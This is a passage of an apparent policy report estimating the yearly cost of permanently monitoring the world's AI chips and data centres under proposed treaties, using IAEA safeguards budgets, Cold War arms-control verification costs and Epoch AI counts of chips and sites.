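# The Annual Cost of Permanently Monitoring the World's AI Computing Power

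## What a compute monitoring regime would do and what counts as its cost

Compute monitoring means tracking where the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are located, who holds them, and what kind of work they do. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on it. Some would set it up by treaty, while in others one state or a bloc of allies would keep the hardware away from everyone else. The proposals usually set no end date, so monitoring would be an ongoing expense, and its annual cost would affect whether governments start such a regime and can sustain it.

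### Chips, training and data centres

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are huge arrays of adjustable numbers. Training a network means running data through it repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and call the computing power behind it compute. Using the system after training is called inference. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so a monitor may struggle to tell from the outside whether a data center is serving customers or training a more capable successor.

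AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. Analysts usually measure mixed stocks of them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. A data centre houses AI chips, sometimes a hundred thousand or more, and supplies electricity, cooling and very fast cabling. The cabling must be fast because training spreads one calculation across many chips that constantly exchange results.

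Trained models are files and training methods are ideas, so both are easy to copy and can cross borders undetected. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same draft agreement concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and gives this as the reason for targeting hardware. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and a large collection of them needs a power supply that is hard to hide. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) projected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

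The supply chain is narrow too. Belfield points out that many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three manufacturers worldwide. By comparison, the dual-use goods handled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that controls nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to fabricate them. Belfield helped produce an estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so a monitor can ignore the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

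Compute is only a proxy for AI systems' abilities, which are the real concern. Scher and colleagues would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can predict them reliably before training. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow increasingly capable systems unless somebody lowered it or slowed research on algorithms. China's emerging chip supply chain also weakens the chokepoints somewhat.

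### What the proposals would require

The most detailed scheme is a draft by Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer could go ahead only after disclosing its code and data and getting written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², it would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low compared with domestic rules in 2024, which Belfield says clustered around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level of MIRI's ban. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by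 mid-2025.

Outsiders cannot easily count operations, so most of the draft's rules apply to chips. Any linked group with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site, a data centre that its owner has reported to the monitors. The limit is set at 16 partly because of how long training would take on that many chips. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared site under the limit could therefore complete small training runs but would struggle to finish a forbidden one.

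States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory onward and continuously verify declared sites. If it suspected an undeclared building, the host state would have 24 hours to allow a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. Scher and colleagues assume that neither the United States nor China would accept anyone else's analysis, so each would also run a separate verification effort with its own intelligence services, and some of the work would be done three times.

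Belfield asks for much less. His International AI Agency would promote AI as well as police it, and he thinks governance of the most advanced systems can focus on the five to ten largest companies. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote checks. Any inspections would cover only the largest clusters, where inspectors might check a few randomly chosen racks for tampering. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would deny top chips to states that had not satisfied the agency. Its chip registry could start with reports from six companies.

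This difference in scope probably affects cost more than any single rule does. Permanently monitoring every cluster worth $500,000 or more is a far bigger undertaking than spot-checking the largest data halls, though how much bigger depends on how many sites fall between the two thresholds.

Either scheme could rely on people or on electronics, and MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes both approaches. In the low-technology version, inspectors visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, which they could start doing almost immediately. In the high-technology version, chips exchange signals with several distant servers, and the delays show roughly where each chip is. To tell training from inference, monitors could cap the speed of the links between chips, because large-scale training needs far more traffic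 among them. They could also re-run a sample of logged work on trusted machines.

A well-resourced state could extract the secret key from a present-day chip and fake the chip's location. Scher and colleagues think that chip mechanisms secure enough for use between rival states need another two to five years of development, plus time to get them into the installed stock, and that inspectors would need continuing physical access until then. A regime that began soon would therefore spend heavily on staff at first and might later replace some of them with chip mechanisms.

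### How long, and on whose behalf

MIRI's draft is of "unlimited duration", with a review every three years and a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice. MIRI would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend, and once governments had dealt with misuse and concentration of power. It speaks of this taking decades. But nobody knows whether those conditions are achievable, and people would still know how to build the systems. If the danger returns whenever monitoring stops, it is prudent to plan for an annual cost with no end date.

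A regime could also be meant to protect a monopoly, in which one power builds advanced AI and prevents everyone else from doing so. Belfield's plans partly fit this description. He considers an agency of US allies, without China, more likely than a universal one, and he pairs it with a joint American-led project to train the most advanced systems. Under his plans, however, outsiders could gain access by accepting safeguards.

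The two arrangements would spend money differently. Treaty members file registers, admit inspectors and promise not to hide things from one another's satellites. A monopolist's rivals would not have agreed to any of this, so it would have to spend money on intelligence and export enforcement to get much of what a treaty body gets by asking. It would save the expense of submitting to inspection itself, but it would have fewer partners to share the bill. It would also have no point at which it could stop, because a monopoly needs guarding for as long as it is worth having. In practice the two arrangements overlap. MIRI's draft shuts non-members out of the chip trade and allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence.

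### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are far from doing any of this. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global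 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and make it US policy to seek international agreements to the same end. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In the conference version of their draft, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

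### What counts as the cost

Nobody has run such a regime, so its cost has to be estimated from the most similar existing systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, inspections, seals and cameras, together known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations and laboratories for detecting nuclear explosions. States also check on one another with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which are known in arms control as national technical means.

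The annual cost consists of recurring expenses, not the one-time cost of setting up the regime. Four groups would bear these recurring expenses.

| Who bears the cost | One-time | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring body | First inventory of chips; recruiting inspectors; buying cameras and seals | Salaries, travel, data analysis, replacement of equipment |
| States | Hunting for undeclared chips; new laws and agencies | Intelligence, customs work, export licensing, escorts for inspectors |
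| Chip owners | Moving small clusters into declared sites; retrofitting chips | Registers, activity logs, re-running samples of work |
| Wider economy | Chips switched off until somebody can verify them | Slower networks, interruptions, delayed projects |

Equipment is both a one-time and a recurring cost, because a permanent regime has to replace it as it wears out. Accountants call this replacement recapitalisation. A camera network that costs $100 million and lasts ten years adds $10 million to the annual cost.

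States fund the monitoring body, so adding their contributions to its budget would count the same money twice. Under MIRI's draft, the members of the body's Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would pay for it. If the body charged fees to chip owners instead, the total cost would stay the same.

Lost output is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues list the benefits of more capable AI among the things their plan gives up, and that loss might well exceed everything else in the table. But the ban causes that loss, which would be the same whether checking compliance took a hundred inspectors or ten thousand. Monitoring itself causes only the output lost when chips stand idle during an inspection or when links are kept slow to make training impractical.

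Even a small loss of working time can be expensive. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents holds about $3.1 billion of chips at the 2025 price. If the chips last four years, they lose about $780 million of value a year, so each one per cent of working time lost to monitoring costs the owner nearly $8 million a year in chips alone. Enforcement is a separate matter. Sanctions or strikes against a violator could be enormously expensive, but they happen too irregularly to have a sensible annual price.

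The regime's measured cost also depends on the baseline. Total economic cost counts every resource the monitoring uses, including those that governments already own, while the net addition to their budgets counts only what they would not otherwise have spent. If a reconnaissance satellite photographs a data centre on a pass it would have made anyway, the defence budget barely rises, but the satellite misses a picture of something else, and the total cost includes the value of that lost picture. The gap between the two measures is likely to be widest for intelligence, because MIRI expects in its draft that the American and Chinese efforts will build on the services both countries already have. A finance ministry deciding whether to join would look at the net addition, but the total better measures what the world gives up.

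## How many chips and data centres there would be to watch

### The stock of chips

The best public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. Chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and press reports. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and two-thirds of the computing power. Together, the chips had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation.

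The stock's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

These rates give a rough figure for today. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales by designer, implies that about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, designers will have shipped another 33 million during 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of December, with roughly 40 million running.

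The number of physical chips is growing more slowly than computing power because each new chip does more work. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, which supplied 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. At that ratio, the 33 million H100-equivalents of 2026 are about 13 million chips, and the world total is about 33 million chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported that the world was on pace for 200 million chips by the end of 2028, but they applied a nine-month doubling time to the number of chips, while Epoch AI applies it to the computing power added each quarter. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, the 2028 total will be closer to 85 million chips. The difference matters for monitoring because serial numbers and seals go on physical chips.

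All of these counts are uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two, or about 1.5 in either direction. The one good external check comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. The model is least reliable for Amazon's chips.

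Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips either. It thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, and retirements have hardly mattered so far because most chips are new. For leading designs, though, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was only 3.9 years. Older chips can still do plenty of training below the frontier, so a monitor could not ignore them. The roughly 13 million chips of 2026 will probably leave service between 2029 and 2032, and somebody would have to confirm that their owners scrapped them rather than diverted them.

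### Owners and countries

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This concentration of ownership helps a narrow scheme like Belfield's.

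The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A register of owners would therefore show where to send an inspector, but the inspector would still need the cloud company's records to learn who was training what. A significant minority of chips belongs to smaller owners, whom Epoch AI groups as "Other", and they would generate a lot of paperwork relative to the number of chips they own.

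Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, puts Europe's share at 5 per cent. The Chinese figure is the least certain, partly because smuggled chips may make up a third of the country's compute.

### The largest sites

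Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 sites, some of them unfinished. A site can include several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart. Together, the sites have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware (IT power), or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Five American states contain 37 of the sites, including 15 in Texas. The table compares the five largest sites with Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The Horinger figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

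| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

In early November, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Horinger at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The later figure for Colossus 2 in the table lowers that share to 5.5 per cent. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data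 centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The gap makes it awkward to set a threshold for a treaty. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would currently cover many American campuses but not Horinger, although another building due to open there in late December should bring it just above that level. American negotiators would probably want a lower threshold so that both sides were inspected, but many more sites would then need inspecting.

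Nobody outside China knows how many large sites the country has. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, includes only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treat verified Chinese capacity as a lower bound. China's own count for 2023 was 633 large or very large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" (Hanso, *More than Meets the AI*, 2025). Most of the 633 may contain few AI chips or none, but a monitor would have to check.

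The list is incomplete, even for the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-centre count estimates that the listed sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and often miss those below 100 megawatts. About 80 per cent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

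Large sites also change quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts during November. If the increase reflects new equipment and not a correction, the owner added roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents in a few weeks, much less than the 90 days that MIRI's draft allows between register updates.

Much of the new computing power is going into bigger campuses, which helps the monitor because the number of sites need not grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world stock does. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the stock has grown.

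### How the count rises as the threshold falls

No public source counts the smaller clusters, so their number has to be extrapolated. The estimates below start from 40 million running H100-equivalents, of which the listed sites hold 46 per cent. They assume that unlisted large campuses hold another 10 per cent, and that the four size bands below 100,000 hold 25, 12, 5 and 2 per cent, from largest to smallest. They also assume that the average cluster in each band is two and a half times the band's lower limit. For example, the largest of the four bands starts at 10,000, so its average cluster has 25,000 H100-equivalents. Its 25 per cent of the stock is 10 million, which would fill 400 clusters of that size.

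| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites or clusters at or above it | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2–3 | Measured |
| 100,000 when complete | 120 | 100–200 | 99 measured, the rest extrapolated |
| 10,000 | 500 | 300–1,000 | Extrapolated |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,500–5,000 | Extrapolated, with a partial check |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,000–30,000 | Extrapolated |
| 16 | 30,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Extrapolated |

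The 99 listed sites only roughly match the second row. Epoch AI usually lists only sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts when fully built, but it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. At the efficiency of the five largest American sites, 100 megawatts is about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

The partial check in the fourth row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The survey found more than 500 systems that, when they opened, had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance. In early 2025 the leading system had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so the threshold was about 2,000. The survey covered 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. If it covered the same share of systems, there were between 2,500 and 5,000 in total. That is somewhat above the table's figure, but the survey goes back to 2019, when much smaller machines met the threshold.

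The bottom two rows are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory* lists 18,121 data centres of every kind, and most are probably not AI sites. But one building can house many customers' clusters, and a cluster of a few dozen chips fits in a university basement that no directory lists. Sixteen H100s need at most about 40 kilowatts with cooling, assuming Epoch AI's typical figure of 1,000 watts per chip and its multiplier of 2.5 for overheads.

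On these assumptions, lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 adds about 400 sites, which hold a quarter of the world's compute. Lowering it from 100 to 16 adds 20,000 clusters, which hold 2 per cent. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on how much a violator could do with a small cluster, and small clusters become more dangerous over time as a given capability requires less compute.

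Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, many small owners would presumably move their chips into shared, declared halls, which would reduce the number of sites. If all the clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into halls of 1,000 each, their combined 2.8 million would fill about 2,800 halls, and inspectors would have roughly 5,000 sites to cover instead of 30,000. Some owners would resist moving, especially hospitals and laboratories that keep chips next to sensitive data.

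A threshold fixed in H100-equivalents also becomes stricter as chips improve. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, seven new chips already exceed MIRI's limit. If performance per chip keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, a single chip will exceed it by about the end of 2030. Growth could well be slower, because part of the past improvement came from lower numerical precision, which offers little further gain. But with a fixed limit, the number of clusters above it will rise even if nobody builds a new data centre.

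### What the world spends on AI data centres

Annual spending on AI data centres is a baseline for judging the monitoring costs given later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview reports that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. With GDP at about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion a year. If the United States accounts for 72 per cent of world spending, as it does of compute, the world was spending about $600 billion a year.

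Construction costs give a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. If the running stock grew from 16 million to 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the increase needed about 22 gigawatts at the efficiency of the five largest American sites, which would cost about $830 billion.

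The first estimate reflects the pace of spending at the start of 2026, before most of the year's growth, and may include some ordinary computing. The second is the full price of capacity that opened during the year, including money that owners spent earlier, and any error in the growth rate directly affects it. A round figure of $700 billion for 2026 is reasonable, with a range from $500 billion to $1 trillion. Each $1 billion a year of monitoring would be about 0.14 per cent of the $700 billion.

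Spending at this level may not last. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big American owners would exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend increasingly on reserves and outside finance. If investment fell, the existing chips would still need watching for several years, and an unchanged monitoring budget would equal a larger share of the industry's spending.

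## The cost of sending inspectors: IAEA safeguards and arms treaties

The closest existing model for inspecting data centres is the IAEA, which has sent inspectors to civilian nuclear sites since the early 1960s. It publishes its budget and workload, so anyone can estimate what a visit costs. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union also inspected each other's missile bases and factories under arms control treaties. The cost figures for those treaties are much rougher, but the treaties show how two rivals inspect each other, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft.

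### How a safeguards inspection works

A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA first declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it. Plant operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and stays, and a national authority reports the totals to the IAEA in Vienna. The IAEA measures the material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards at 1,388 facilities and smaller locations.

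*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) explains how specialists at headquarters plan inspections. Before anyone travels, they work out how the state could get material for a bomb and how long each route would take. A route that takes two years or less counts as near-term, and five years or more as long-term. Short routes and sensitive materials get more frequent and more thorough checks. The specialists then choose the visits and instruments for that state, and try to fit several checks into one trip.

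At the plant, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports. They count items, read serial numbers and measure some of the material with radiation detectors. They may take samples for laboratory analysis, or wipe surfaces to pick up stray particles of uranium and plutonium. They also check that the plant still matches its declared design. Most states have accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors into other places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, 183 of that year's 3,011 field checks were these short-notice visits.

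Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A seal on a container or door shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records what moves. In 2024 the IAEA checked about 25,800 seals and had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities. Instruments at 167 facilities sent their data remotely. Only about one facility in six had an IAEA camera, because the agency concentrates its equipment where the material is most dangerous.

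In the last step, analysts at headquarters combine the accounts, measurements and recordings with satellite images and published information. The number of commercial images the IAEA buys rose from 1,768 in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025, while the number of field checks fell to just under 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA then draws a conclusion about each state. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For 92 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

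The IAEA cannot reach a conclusion about a state that keeps inspectors out, however much it spends. It had no access to North Korea's nuclear sites in 2024 and could only watch them from a distance. In June 2026 the European Union blamed Iran's lack of cooperation for the agency's inability to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

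### What the IAEA spends

The IAEA has budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, out of an operational regular budget of €436.1 million. Member states' compulsory contributions pay for nearly all of it. The breakdown below comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| Part of the 2026 verification budget | € million |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out safeguards in the states | 68.6 |
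| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information and communication technology | 18.2 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |

The divisions that run the inspections account for 40 per cent of the money. Travel is also a small item. The IAEA plans to spend €18.2 million on travel in 2026 across all its work, including cancer treatment, farming and reactor safety. Salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of its operational budget.

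Beyond its regular budget, the IAEA lists a further €40.2 million of running costs and €11.1 million of capital projects for verification as "unfunded", meaning it hopes donors will pay for them. Including these and €1.0 million of capital spending from the regular budget, the total requirement is €223.7 million. The unfunded items include all €8.4 million of a programme for managing safeguards equipment over its working life, which a permanent regime could not treat as optional.

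In 2023, the most recent year with matching figures for money, staff and work, the IAEA had a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, €28 million in extrabudgetary money and 848 staff. They carried out 3,136 field checks and spent 14,302 days in the field, with 1,367 facilities and locations under safeguards.

According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* issue, a core group of the department's staff, about 275 inspectors, goes out regularly. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, which may include staff who inspect only occasionally. If there are 275 inspectors, each spends an average of 52 days a year in the field. At 200 working days per full-time job, these field days amount to about 72 jobs, or 8 per cent of the department. The other 92 per cent of working time goes on preparation, travel, equipment, analysis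 and administration.

### What a visit costs, and what the average hides

Dividing spending by workload gives a cost per unit. The quickest estimate in the table divides the 2026 budget by rounded workloads from earlier years, but this mixes years and leaves out donors' money and the agency's central administration. The other rows use 2023 figures throughout.

| Costs included | Per facility or location | Per field check | Per field day |
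|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget, earlier years' work | €130,000 | €57,000 | €12,000 |
| 2023 regular budget | €119,000 | €52,000 | €11,300 |
| The same, plus extrabudgetary money | €139,000 | €61,000 | €13,300 |
| The same, plus a share of central administration | €172,000 | €75,000 | €16,400 |

The share of administration is an estimate. In 2026 the IAEA's central services, which include its directors, lawyers, buildings and recruitment, will cost €94.6 million, or 28 per cent of what its other programmes spend. The same percentage of the €162 million for 2023 is €45 million, which brings the total to €235 million. A new inspectorate would also need lawyers and buildings, so the total in the bottom row is the fairest figure to use for it. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is about $270 million a year, or $19,000 per day an inspector spends in the field.

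Mixing the years matters little, since the mixed figures are within about 10 per cent of those for the 2023 regular budget. The averages are more misleading. A university laboratory with a few grams of uranium and a plant that reprocesses tonnes of spent fuel each count as one location, although the plant may need inspectors for much of the year. Adding a day at a plant that inspectors already visit would cost far less than the average of $19,000, and cancelling a day would save far less, because the IAEA pays for its laboratories, software and analysts either way.

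States and operators bear costs that never appear in the IAEA's accounts. Operators measure their own material, keep the books and stop work when inspectors need to see something. National authorities check the reports and escort the inspectors. The IAEA also shares the use of 411 cameras owned by state or regional authorities, sends samples to 26 outside laboratories and draws on support programmes run by 24 members. According to the EU statement, the European Commission and member governments provide financial and in-kind help as well. Nobody appears to publish a worldwide total for these contributions. It could easily rival the agency's own budget, given that more than a thousand sites must keep accounts every working day, while inspectors spend only ten person-days a year at an average site.

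Some staff costs are also missing because they fall due later. The IAEA pays its retired employees' health insurance out of each year's budget and has set nothing aside for future bills. At the end of 2023 it owed about €409 million for this insurance across all its programmes. A monitoring body that employed inspectors indefinitely would build up the same kind of debt unless its members paid into a reserve from the start.

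### What rivals paid to inspect each other

The best public estimates for inspections between rivals come from *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress. The report covers five agreements that had not yet been signed, ratified or brought into force. It estimates the annual cost to the United States alone, including both inspections abroad and hosting foreign inspectors at home. US consumer prices have risen about 2.5-fold since then, so the right-hand column of the table multiplies the estimates by 2.5.

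| Agreement | Annual cost, millions of 1990 dollars | Annual cost, millions of today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 100–390 | 250–980 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 25–100 | 60–250 |
| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | 50–100 | 125–250 |
| Chemical weapons | 15–70 | 40–175 |
| All five | 190–660 | 475–1,650 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles and cost the United States an estimated $35 million to $75 million a year, or about $90 million to $190 million today. Each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out of the gate. Continuous monitoring at a single gate cost an estimated $10 million to $30 million a year, or $25 million to $75 million today. These estimates are rough, but even the low end for a single gate is more than a hundred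 times the IAEA's average cost per facility.

The ranges are wide because the negotiators had not finished. In the summer of 1990, nobody knew how many inspections START would allow, or what kinds. The Congressional Budget Office expected START to be the most expensive of the five, partly because inspectors would monitor key factories continuously. An estimate for a compute treaty has the same problem today, since the number of resident teams would probably affect the cost more than anything else the negotiators decided.

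The office also estimated total economic costs, so the budget increase would have been smaller than the figures in the table. Air force pilots could carry inspectors on training flights they needed anyway, and soldiers could act as escorts alongside their other duties. A compute regime would have fewer such savings, because governments do not already employ thousands of data-centre engineers with time to spare.

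Even so, START alone might have cost one of its two parties as much as the IAEA's entire safeguards department costs today, and possibly over three times as much. Part of the gap exists because the American figures include the host's costs and the IAEA's do not. Mutual distrust also raised the cost of START. Each side assumed the other would cheat if it could and spy on anything it was allowed to see, so both wanted permanent teams, special sensors and plenty of escorts.

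The Congressional Budget Office expected the five arms agreements to cut American defence spending by about $9.2 billion a year, at least thirteen times the annual cost of verifying them. A compute treaty would save governments little money that they could spend on inspectors, because companies pay for most AI chips.

### Applying these costs to data centres

The nuclear comparison works best for large declared sites. A data-centre campus stays in one place, and its owner already tracks every server by serial number. Inspectors can count racks much as they count fuel assemblies, and they can seal a rack or point a camera at a loading dock. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a few record systems would cover most of it. A team could also visit several campuses in Texas in one trip.

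The number of seals would be manageable too, at least for the biggest sites. A campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 40,000 recent chips, which fill about 560 racks at 72 chips per rack. The IAEA checks enough seals in a year to put one on every rack at 46 such campuses.

The number of days inspectors would spend at each site gives a rough cost. Suppose five people visit each of the 120 largest campuses for five days, six times a year, or 150 field days per campus. Sites between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents get 40 days a year, and smaller sites get 10, which is close to the IAEA's average. Suppose also that owners of clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents move them into 2,800 shared halls. Each row of the table adds a group of sites to those in the rows above.

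| Smallest site that inspectors visit (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Field days a year | Annual cost at $19,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 | 18,000 | $340 million |
| 10,000 | 500 | 33,200 | $630 million |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 52,200 | $990 million |
| 16, after small clusters move | 5,200 | 80,200 | $1.5 billion |

The visit frequencies are assumptions, and the cost is proportional to them. Belfield's spot checks might need only 20 days a site, or about $46 million a year for 120 sites. Visiting every site down to MIRI's limit would take about 4,800 staff, including 1,500 inspectors, if the new body worked as the IAEA does. That is five to six times the size of the IAEA's safeguards department. If small owners kept their clusters where they were, the number of sites would rise from 5,200 to about 30,000. Even three field days at each small cluster would then bring the total to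 about $2.6 billion.

The owner of a large campus would care less about the inspectors' pay than about interruptions to computing. At $19,000 a day, 150 field days cost about $2.9 million. A campus with $3.1 billion of chips loses the same amount if the chips stand idle for 32 hours in a year, so a cheap inspection that halts them for two days costs more than a careful one that leaves them running.

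### Where the nuclear comparison fails

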